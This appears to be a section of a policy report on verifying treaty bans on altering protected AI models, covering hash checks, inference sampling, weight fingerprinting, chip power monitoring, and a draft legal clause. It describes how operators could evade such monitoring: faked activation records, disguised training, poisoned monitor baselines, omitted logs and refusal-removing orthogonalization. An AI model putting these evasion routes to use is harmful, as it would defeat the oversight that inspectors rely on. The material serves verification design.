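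A different hash proves tampering only if honest compression can produce just one result. Otherwise, a small edit can go undetected. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2 percent of the weights could pass for normal variation, and that a targeted edit could evade their statistical test. They also found one compiler setting that produced the same file on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A treaty could require custodians to use such a setting and record it.

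### Checking a running service

Inspectors can also check the answers customers receive. The custodian keeps a log of inputs, answers and the seeds that determined the random choice of tokens. An inspector picks a sample from the log, runs it through a trusted copy of the registered model and compares the results. This check works wherever the change is stored, since a merged adapter, a soft prompt and steering code can all alter the answers. It also takes less computing time than generating the answers did, because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

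The inspector cannot insist on identical answers, because of the rounding differences between chips. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same input through Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token. Their own method measures how far each token departs from what the trusted copy would have chosen. Most inference software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The trusted copy uses the same seed, so it adds the same random numbers. The measure is

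*δ = highest total − total of the token in the log*

Here is an invented example with three possible tokens.

| Token | Score | Random number | Total | *δ* if the log contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| B | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 | 0.01 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 2.20 |

The trusted copy picks token A. Rounding could easily explain token B in the log, but is unlikely to explain token C. The inspector averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the average with the range seen in runs known to be correct.

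Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the service used the correct version. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from correct versions almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Detecting that the cache had been rounded to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the correct runs came from a mixture of chips and setups, the method could not reliably detect the smallest changes to the largest model, such as slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens. It could reliably detect them when the trusted copy ran on the same kind of chip and software as the service, so inspectors should have matching equipment.

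These experiments covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not adapters, steering or orthogonalization. An adapter that affects most answers should be at least as easy to detect as rounding. An edit aimed at refusals could be harder to detect, because it may barely change the answers to ordinary questions. The sample should therefore include many requests that the registered model would refuse.

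Steering that applies only to selected customers is harder still. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic planned and then abandoned would have affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case:

*1 − 0.9997^10,000 = 0.95*

But averaging over the whole sample would hide that one answer. If the inspector instead tested each answer separately, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test would also flag about 100 unaltered answers, and the inspector would have to examine all the flagged answers more closely.

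A custodian could also leave the steered conversations out of its log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data center and the outside world to capture all traffic, so that inspectors can later replay samples in a separate facility. This would make omissions much harder to hide, but would also expose customers' conversations unless the inspectors' facility kept them confidential.

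Activations give a stronger signal than tokens. If the service saves a compressed record of its activations, Karvonen and colleagues can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. An earlier activation-based method, *TOPLOC* (2025), detected a different model, prompt or number format with 100 percent accuracy in its own experiments, though Karvonen and colleagues report that it misses minor changes such as quantization. An operator could evade activation checks by writing an answer with an altered model, running the finished text through the registered one and submitting those activations. The records would match because they show only that the registered model processed the text. Comparing tokens under a fixed seed closes this loophole.

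Similar checks could cover changes that a treaty permits. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records activations during fine-tuning and inference, and the client recomputes selected blocks of the calculation in protected hardware. An inspector could use such a record to confirm that a custodian carried out an approved repair as described.

A mathematical proof that a computation was correct would give more certainty than sampling, but producing one is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

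A failed check does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's software from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some companies that served Kimi K2, an open model, scored only 61 to 72 percent on a rough measure of how closely the model's tool use matched that of a reference version. A treaty would need a way to investigate mismatches before treating them as violations.

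### Tracing a suspect model

An inspector who suspects that a model outside the custodian's control was made from a protected one can compare their weights directly, if the weights are available. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately have unrelated weights. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.

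*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares samples of the weights in this way, along with several other statistics. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In the main test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models, including fine-tuned models and one descended from a merge. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. That is a small test, and a tool with a false match rate of nearly 3 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no false matches.

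The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. In the earlier example with three weights, the average of the math and medical versions differed from the base model by (0.2, −0.2, 0). The inspector looks for the amounts of the two task vectors that add up to this difference:

*β₁ × (0.4, 0, −0.2) + β₂ × (0, −0.4, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.2, 0)*

The first weight gives *β₁* = 0.5 and the second gives *β₂* = 0.5, and these values also fit the third. For a real merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But they had to know which models might be in the mixture, and the wrong candidates would give misleading proportions.

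Reordering a model's internal units can disguise its origin, because a direct comparison of the weights then fails. Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions, don't change when the units are reordered. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, used them on more than 110 pairs of models. They could distinguish models with a common base from models of the same series and from unrelated ones, while earlier tests often confused the last two groups. *SELF* (2025), which also uses singular values, recognized relatives of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning and pruning, and matched a merged model to its parents. But *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models, merging and fine-tuning meant to defeat such tests need further study.

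An ancestry test can show that a model descends from a protected one, but not when somebody altered it or whether its safeguards are weaker. Very light fine-tuning can also look like compression. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool classed one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B as a compressed copy because its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9998. If a treaty allowed compression but not fine-tuning, this test could not reliably tell them apart.

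If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the inspector has to rely on its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends short random prompts to the suspect and its possible parent and counts how often both give the same next token. It then compares the suspect with several unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any of the unrelated models, the test reports a relationship. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all real ones. Heavy fine-tuning can make the test less sensitive, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design it to detect deliberately disguised models.

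No test based on weights can detect distillation, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out, because the student's weights do not come from the teacher. An inspector who tested a student would find only the base model its developer started from. The student's answers may resemble the teacher's, but an independent model trained on similar text may also produce similar answers, which Nikolić and colleagues list as a possible cause of false accusations. Records of bulk requests to the protected model would probably be better evidence.

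### Monitoring the chips

Monitoring the chips can reveal training while it happens, without access to the model. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the first step would be to determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The clearest sign of ordinary training is the weight update, during which the chip briefly draws less power because the update's speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data.

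Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured this with a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after fitting it to examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, when adapter training was mixed with a lot of ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent.

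Chips also have built-in sensors, which can be read with almost no overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities from nine types of chip to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect. The method also works only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, which would require new hardware protections.

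Both studies taught software to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only permitted work, so that anything different would raise an alarm. On one chip running a small model, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a data center with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a large facility would need a much lower rate or an automatic way to check alarms.

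The recordings of permitted work that set the monitor's alarm level are a weak point. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work, the monitor missed all the training in one of the disguised runs and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chips do during these recordings.

None of this helps much in detecting orthogonalization and merging, which need no training. A person can do them on an ordinary computer with enough memory and then move the result to the monitored chips, where loading it looks like loading any other model. Steering adds so little computation to normal inference that its effect on power use is probably too small to notice. Checking the model's files and answers is a much better way to find such edits.

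Evolution strategies train a model almost entirely through inference, so a detector that looks for the gradient update might miss them, although a monitor like Kimpson's might detect that the work differs from normal service. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory change, and rates this as moderately feasible within three years. Such a monitor could also catch test-time training, which restores the original weights before anyone inspects the file, but it would not catch edits made before the weights were loaded.

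Better hardware will take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are also the least mature. It cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature.

Small projects may escape even perfect monitoring. The draft agreement leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and these are enough for most fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues designed their verification plan for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three of its six layers rely on people instead of devices: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These could in principle uncover an edit that took one minute on a private computer. But whether they succeed depends partly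 on how many people know about the violation, and one engineer can orthogonalize a model alone.

### Models that are already public

Inspectors know where a custodian's model is, so they can compare it with the registered version. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how many copies exist or can recall them, and anyone with a copy can alter it in private. Regulators can therefore enforce a ban on altering these models only against public acts, such as sharing, hosting or selling access to altered versions.

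Many altered versions already circulate. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models that their makers had deliberately altered to refuse fewer requests, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and 547 merges. A language model classified the candidates, so the figures are approximate. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after the release of a tool that automated the process.

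An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That makes about 179 million downloads, but the number of users could be far lower or higher. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve it to many people. Some models also spread through other sites, such as ModelScope.

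Removing an original altered model from a site does little by itself, because other people have usually copied it. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original, mostly from accounts that had not made the originals. These copies run on ordinary computers, and some are on other sites. But three accounts had published 52 percent of the compressed copies, so a ban that targeted such accounts could make altered models harder to find and use, though it could not eliminate them. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

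Hosting sites would first have to identify the altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that only 16.5 percent of the models that refused fewer requests carried Hugging Face's content warning. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the site had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and they cite an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of models did not name the model they were derived from. Their tool checks a model with 7 billion weights in about two minutes. At that speed, 100 computers could check the whole site in about 40 days, so the number of models alone would not prevent screening.

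The harder problem is that most altered models have ordinary uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16 percent to models given further general training and 4 percent to quantized ones. A site that removed every altered version of a public model would remove all of these. To remove only models with weakened safeguards, it would have to test how each one behaves, which takes much longer than comparing weights. People could still move the forbidden versions to a site in a country outside the treaty.

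## Writing the definition and testing it on cases

If an inspector finds that a custodian's files no longer match their hashes, the mismatch is a violation only if a rule makes it one. Drafters have five main ways to write that rule. They can list banned techniques, or they can forbid any change to the model's parameters, any departure from a registered configuration, any change that weakens safeguards, or anything not on an approved list.

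### Five forms of definition

A list of banned techniques gives companies the most certainty. An engineer can check the list before starting work, and an inspector knows what to look for. But people can switch to a technique that is not on the list. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) discusses this kind of "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of its examples is the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. Seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities, and the rules did not cover these crops because they were not technically "genetically modified".

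New ways of altering models keep appearing too. *IWIBench* (2026) tests edits that change a model's weights without gradients. One aim is to make a model treat "saffron" as the word for a cube while leaving its other abilities intact. A list that named only the training methods known when governments signed the treaty would not cover such edits.

Lists can still help inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals determine what inspectors verify, but they do not define a chemical weapon. An AI treaty could likewise list known techniques in an annex and define alteration in more general terms.

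An approved list solves the problem of new methods, because a technique nobody has examined stays unlawful. But two runs of an approved fine-tuning method may affect a model's refusals very differently, so approval has to depend on the outcome as well as the method. Choi and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on planned changes to medical devices similarly recommends that makers record, but not implement, any modification that fails its acceptance criteria. The list would also have to include routine work such as copying files, or a custodian would break the treaty through ordinary maintenance.

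A ban on any change to parameters is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare hashes. It would cover every edit in *IWIBench*, where the editor can change only the weights. The ban would miss steering, and companies would argue about whether adapters and soft prompts count as parameters.

Recording the whole configuration, including the code and settings, avoids most of those arguments. US nuclear regulation uses a similar approach. Under the rule in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a nuclear plant's operator may depart from the plant description in the safety report it filed with the regulator without a license amendment, unless the change meets one of eight criteria. These include "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of a known type of accident, and the possibility of a new type. The operator decides for itself whether a change meets any of them,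 keeps a written evaluation and reports its changes at least every two years.

A registered configuration also covers accidental changes. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes how an automatic file migration replaced the weights behind two of the systems under test during an experiment, without any action by the operator. The paper recommends recording which weights produced each response, and a treaty could require custodians to do this.

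The drawback is that a mismatch does not show whether the difference matters, since a new arithmetic library and a missing filter would both count as departures. Letting the operator decide whether it matters, as the nuclear rule does, works only if the operator can predict a change's effects. A custodian can measure how new chips affect next-token probabilities but cannot predict how fine-tuning will affect refusals.

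A ban on weakening safeguards targets the harm directly. It allows repairs and treats steering and weight edits alike, but someone has to decide what to compare. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes that an updated system remains the same if it keeps its function and its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets those commitments to the same degree. In one of his examples, a vendor sells two airport face-recognition systems that are equally accurate but differ in speed. Whether they count as the same system depends partly on whether speed is one of the commitments.

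CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is hard to discern, so function gives little guidance for a frontier model. The treaty would therefore need a list of the safeguards each model must keep.

The five forms also divide the burden of proof differently.

| Form | What the regulator must prove | What the company must prove |
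|---|---|---|
| Banned techniques | The company used a listed technique | Nothing |
| Any change to parameters | The stored numbers differ | Nothing, but it may dispute what counts as a parameter |
| Departure from a registered configuration | The running version differs from the registered one | An exception covers the difference |
| Weakened safeguards | The altered model is less safe than the original | Nothing, unless the treaty reverses the burden |
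| Approved list | Someone changed the model | The change used an approved technique and met its conditions |

The burden of proof can decide a case when test results are uncertain. Suppose a registered model gives real help with 2.0 percent of harmful requests and a company's altered version with 2.5 percent, in tests of 1,000 requests each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to +1.8 percentage points. If the regulator had to prove that the altered version was worse, the regulator would lose, because the interval includes zero. If the company had to prove that its version was at most 1 percentage point worse, the company would lose, because the interval extends to 1.8.

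Keeping the original model helps either side make its case. Hacker and Holweg note that testers can try to reproduce a harmful output on the original model. If they can't do so under standard conditions, the modification probably caused the output.

A ban can use both tests. A departure from the registered configuration is easy to prove, so it is a good test of whether someone has altered a model. The effect on safeguards is a better test of whether to allow the alteration, and the company that wants it should bear the burden of proof.

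### Which properties separate the cases

A drafter also has to choose which features of a change to mention. The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues lists six: the mechanism, the goal, the data, the persistence of the change, its scope within the model's structure, and the type of model. They also sorted their 48 techniques into nine families, but the families overlapped so much that a technique was typically about as similar to those in another family as to those in its own. Features are therefore a better basis for a legal definition than family names.

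The table applies three of the properties to ten cases. The taxonomy has no entry for weight orthogonalization, so the table uses the profile of LEACE, a similar method that removes a concept from a model by a calculated projection.

| Case | Mechanism | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Parameter update | Permanent | Removable module |
| Averaged merge | Parameter composition | Permanent | Fused model |
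| Projection built into the weights | Parameter composition | Permanent | Part of the model |
| Same projection at run time | Activation manipulation | Transient, but a stored vector can last | Activations |
| Soft prompt | Parameter update | Permanent | Part of the model |
| A thousand examples in the input | Context injection | One session | Input |
| Quantized serving | Compression | Permanent | Compressed copy |
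| Safety repair by training | Parameter update | Permanent | Part or whole |
| Distilled copy | Transfer between models | Permanent | New model |
| Learning during use | Parameter update | Cumulative | Part of the model |

A definition based on mechanism distinguishes the soft prompt from the thousand examples, although both come before the user's request. It also distinguishes the projection applied to activations from the one applied to parameters, which is unhelpful because the two produce the same answers. Such a definition is safe only if it covers changes to both activations and parameters.

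A test of persistence separates a customer's examples from examples that a custodian places before every request, which Afdideh and colleagues would treat as a lasting part of the product. It also separates learning during use from a single repair. Steering is harder to classify. Afdideh and colleagues call the operation transient because its effect on the activations ends with each request, but they note that a stored vector can be a lasting part of the system. A company accused of breaking a ban on permanent changes could therefore argue that its steering was only temporary.

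The scope of a modification matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A custodian can detach a separate adapter, but has to reload the original weights to undo a merge. Scope is a poor guide to behavior, because a model can behave the same whether an adapter is merged or separate.

A safety repair differs from other fine-tuning only in its goal, and the goal is whatever the developer says it is. LEACE is meant to make models fairer by removing information about a protected attribute, but a similar projection along a different direction can remove refusals. A stated goal can justify considering an exception, but it should not be enough to grant one.

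Data and model type do not help much in deciding these cases. A fixed merge needs no data, and training on harmless data can still cause harm. All ten cases concern the same type of model, so model type only helps to decide which models belong on the register.

The taxonomy omits the effect on behavior, which matters most for a ban that protects safeguards. It also omits filters and other controls on a model's output, so a treaty that copied its categories would allow a custodian to switch off a filter. It leaves out access too, though Afdideh and colleagues suggest adding it later.

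The six properties are more useful in permit applications than in the prohibition itself. Afdideh and colleagues give the example of a log entry for a medical model that was fine-tuned on recent hospital data and given new clinical guidelines. Using the six properties, an applicant would describe this as two changes: a new adapter on unchanged weights and an updated collection of documents. A regulator could then apply different rules to each.

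### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any treaty or bill. It assumes that a treaty body, the Agency, keeps a register of protected models. Each entry records the model's weights, inference code, settings, number formats, filters, standing instructions and maximum input length.

> **Alteration of protected models**
>
> 1\. No one may make, run or supply an altered version of a protected model, except under paragraph 4. No one may offer a different model under a protected model's name.
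>
> 2\. A version is any model whose stored numbers derive wholly or partly from a protected model's weights. It is altered if it differs from the registered configuration, by any method and for any length of time, in:
>
> (a) its weights, biases or other stored numbers, or their format;
>
> (b) the numbers that software supplies to the model, at the input or in any layer;
>
> (c) the code that turns input into scores for the next token; or
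>
> (d) the sampler, filters or other safeguards.
>
> Numbers that the registered code calculates from the current request's ordinary input do not count as a difference.
>
> 3\. Ordinary input means text, images and other data in the forms that the registered configuration accepts from customers. Supplying it does not alter a model. A custodian must enforce the registered input limit, and may add to a customer's request only registered standing instructions and examples, and text saved from the same customer's earlier requests.
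>
> 4\. A custodian may:
>
> (a) after giving notice, copy the model, replace equipment or patch software, if next-token probabilities stay within the registered tolerance;
>
> (b) at any time, switch the model off or restore a version on the Agency's current list;
>
> (c) with a permit, repair a named flaw, if more easily reversible measures have failed and all repairs since registration use no more than 10^20 FLOP in total;
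>
> (d) with a permit, serve a compressed copy, or add an adapter or soft prompt for named customers and a stated use; and
>
> (e) with a permit, let evaluators alter a named copy at a named facility until a fixed date, if no outsider uses the copy and the evaluators delete it afterward.
>
> 5\. Before customers use a version under paragraph 4(c) or 4(d), independent tests must show that, compared with the original registered configuration, no safeguard is weaker and no dangerous capability is stronger by more than a margin set by the Agency.
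>
> 6\. The Agency must prove a difference under paragraph 2. Anyone who relies on paragraph 4 must prove that they meet its conditions, and a good purpose alone is not enough to meet them.

### Ten cases

The verdicts below assume that one custodian holds the weights and controls all access to the model.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Needs a permit | It supplies new numbers to the model's layers, even though the original weights file is unchanged |
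| Averaged merge | Forbidden, except as a permitted repair | The stored numbers differ, and the method is irrelevant |
| Projection built into the weights | Forbidden, except as a permitted repair | The stored numbers differ |
| Same projection at run time | Forbidden, except as a permitted repair | The core code differs |
| Soft prompt | Needs a permit | Trained vectors are not ordinary input |
| A thousand examples in the input | Lawful for a customer | Text is ordinary input |
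| Quantized serving | Needs a permit | The number format differs, and refusals may change |
| Safety repair by training | Needs a permit | The weights differ, but paragraph 4(c) provides an exception |
| Distilled copy | Outside the clause | Its numbers come from the protected model's outputs, not its weights |
| Learning during use | Forbidden | Changes from earlier conversations remain in the weights |

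The clause covers both projections, so a company could not avoid the ban by making its edit in the code instead of the weights.

The clause is strict enough to prohibit a custodian from merging two lawful, registered versions of the same model by averaging them, because merged models can behave very differently from their sources. A custodian that wants to use a merge to restore lost safeguards can apply for a repair permit.

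The soft prompt and the thousand examples may teach the model the same task, but the definition classifies them in opposite ways. At 100 tokens each, the examples add 100,000 tokens of text to the request, which the custodian can read, filter and limit, whereas a soft prompt contains no readable text. If the custodian places the examples before every customer's request, however, paragraph 3 requires registration.

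A repair permit should allow new weights only after other remedies have proved insufficient. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* proposes starting with the remedy that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse, and moving to the next only when tests show that the previous one isn't enough. A change to the weights has to outperform both a new prompt and an adapter on the same test items. Under the clause, a custodian would likewise try registered instructions or a stronger filter before training, and the Agency would have to approve the new configuration.

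Repairs can also interfere with each other. Afdideh and colleagues report that edits made with one well-known knowledge-editing method degrade after about ten successive applications. Paragraph 5 therefore compares each repaired version with the original configuration rather than the previous repair.

The distilled copy is lawful only if the student was not itself a protected model and nobody offers it under the teacher's name.

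A model that learns during use would violate the clause even if the registered code performed the updates, because paragraph 2 exempts only numbers calculated from the current request. Saving a user's preferences as text and adding them to that user's later requests would remain lawful under paragraph 3.

### When many people hold the weights

The clause needs little change if several custodians hold copies of one model, since each copy has to match the same register entry. Ferrario argues that the EU's AI Act lacks its own criterion for deciding whether two systems existing at the same time are the same. Under this clause, custodians whose configurations match could share test results, except those from checks that depend on their chips.

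Once the public can download the weights, a ban on every departure from the original would forbid millions of ordinary adaptations that nobody could police. The definition then has to depend on effects and apply only to public acts. Two paragraphs could replace the first paragraph and the permit system:

> 1\. No one may publish, host or sell access to a version of a listed open model whose safeguards are materially weaker than the original release's, or publish a component made to produce such a version.
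>
> 2\. Anyone who publishes a version must name the models it derives from and publish its results on the Agency's standard safeguard tests.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends, as good practice, that downstream developers test safety again after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and record what the model descends from. The replacement paragraphs would make similar steps a legal condition for publishing.

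Most of the ten verdicts become more lenient. People could publish adapters, merges, soft prompts and quantized copies if they kept the original safeguards. Publishing a projection that suppresses refusals would be unlawful, whether as a weights file or as a separate vector applied at run time. A private user could alter the model or let it learn on a laptop. The Agency would have to prove that a version's safeguards were materially weaker before ordering a site to remove it, but a publisher who supplied no test results would already be in violation.

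The difference between the two versions of the clause creates a loophole. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car to get a tax advantage, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under environmental rules. A custodian could similarly publish a protected model's weights to move the model into the more lenient category. The treaty would therefore have to forbid custodians from releasing protected weights, and keep a model under the strict rules even if someone stole or leaked its weights.

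### Objections

A custodian could break the clause through an automatic file migration that harms no one, which is one objection to such a strict definition. The treaty could keep the definition and still treat minor breaches lightly. It could require the custodian to report the mismatch and restore the registered files, and reserve sanctions for concealment or repeated negligence. The clause does not set out these responses, so they would need a companion article.

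Critics could also call the line between text and trained vectors arbitrary, since both can improve a model's performance. This objection is largely correct if the ban is meant to prevent capability gains, because customers could still get some gains from long sets of examples, tools and scaffolding. If the ban is meant to protect safeguards, the line has a practical basis, because the custodian can monitor ordinary input. It is still imperfect, since someone with access to the weights could optimize an image to act much like a soft prompt, and the clause would treat that image as ordinary input when a customer sent it.

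Applicants may abuse the permits. Yew and colleagues cite an account of how Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a "scientific research" exemption from international whaling rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that toxic chemicals are exempt from the definition of a weapon only if their intended purpose is permitted and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Paragraph 4 similarly limits computation, copies, places, customers and dates, so an inspector need not rely on the applicant's stated intentions. These limits would not stop evaluators from remembering what they learned and using it elsewhere.

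A developer could also prepare for the freeze by registering dozens of specialist versions, or a model trained to rely on documents that customers supply and the developer keeps updating. The clause would then protect all of them. Governments could set an early cutoff date and review each configuration before accepting it, but they would still have to decide how many versions of a model one company may keep.

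The definition still does not cover distillation, in which a company trains an unprotected student model on a protected model's answers. The student could reproduce many of the protected model's abilities without its safeguards. Extending "derive" to cover outputs would formally close this gap, but any model trained on enough text written by the protected model would then count as an altered version, and such text is already widespread on the internet. A separate limit on collecting outputs in bulk would be narrower and easier to enforce, at least while a custodian controls access.

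The permits for repairs and adapters depend on tests that can miss hidden misbehavior, even if the clause puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A government unwilling to accept that risk could delete paragraphs 4(c) and 4(d) and allow only maintenance, restoration and evaluation. Any flaw present in every registered version would then stay in the weights, and the custodian could only use filters to work around it or switch the model off.
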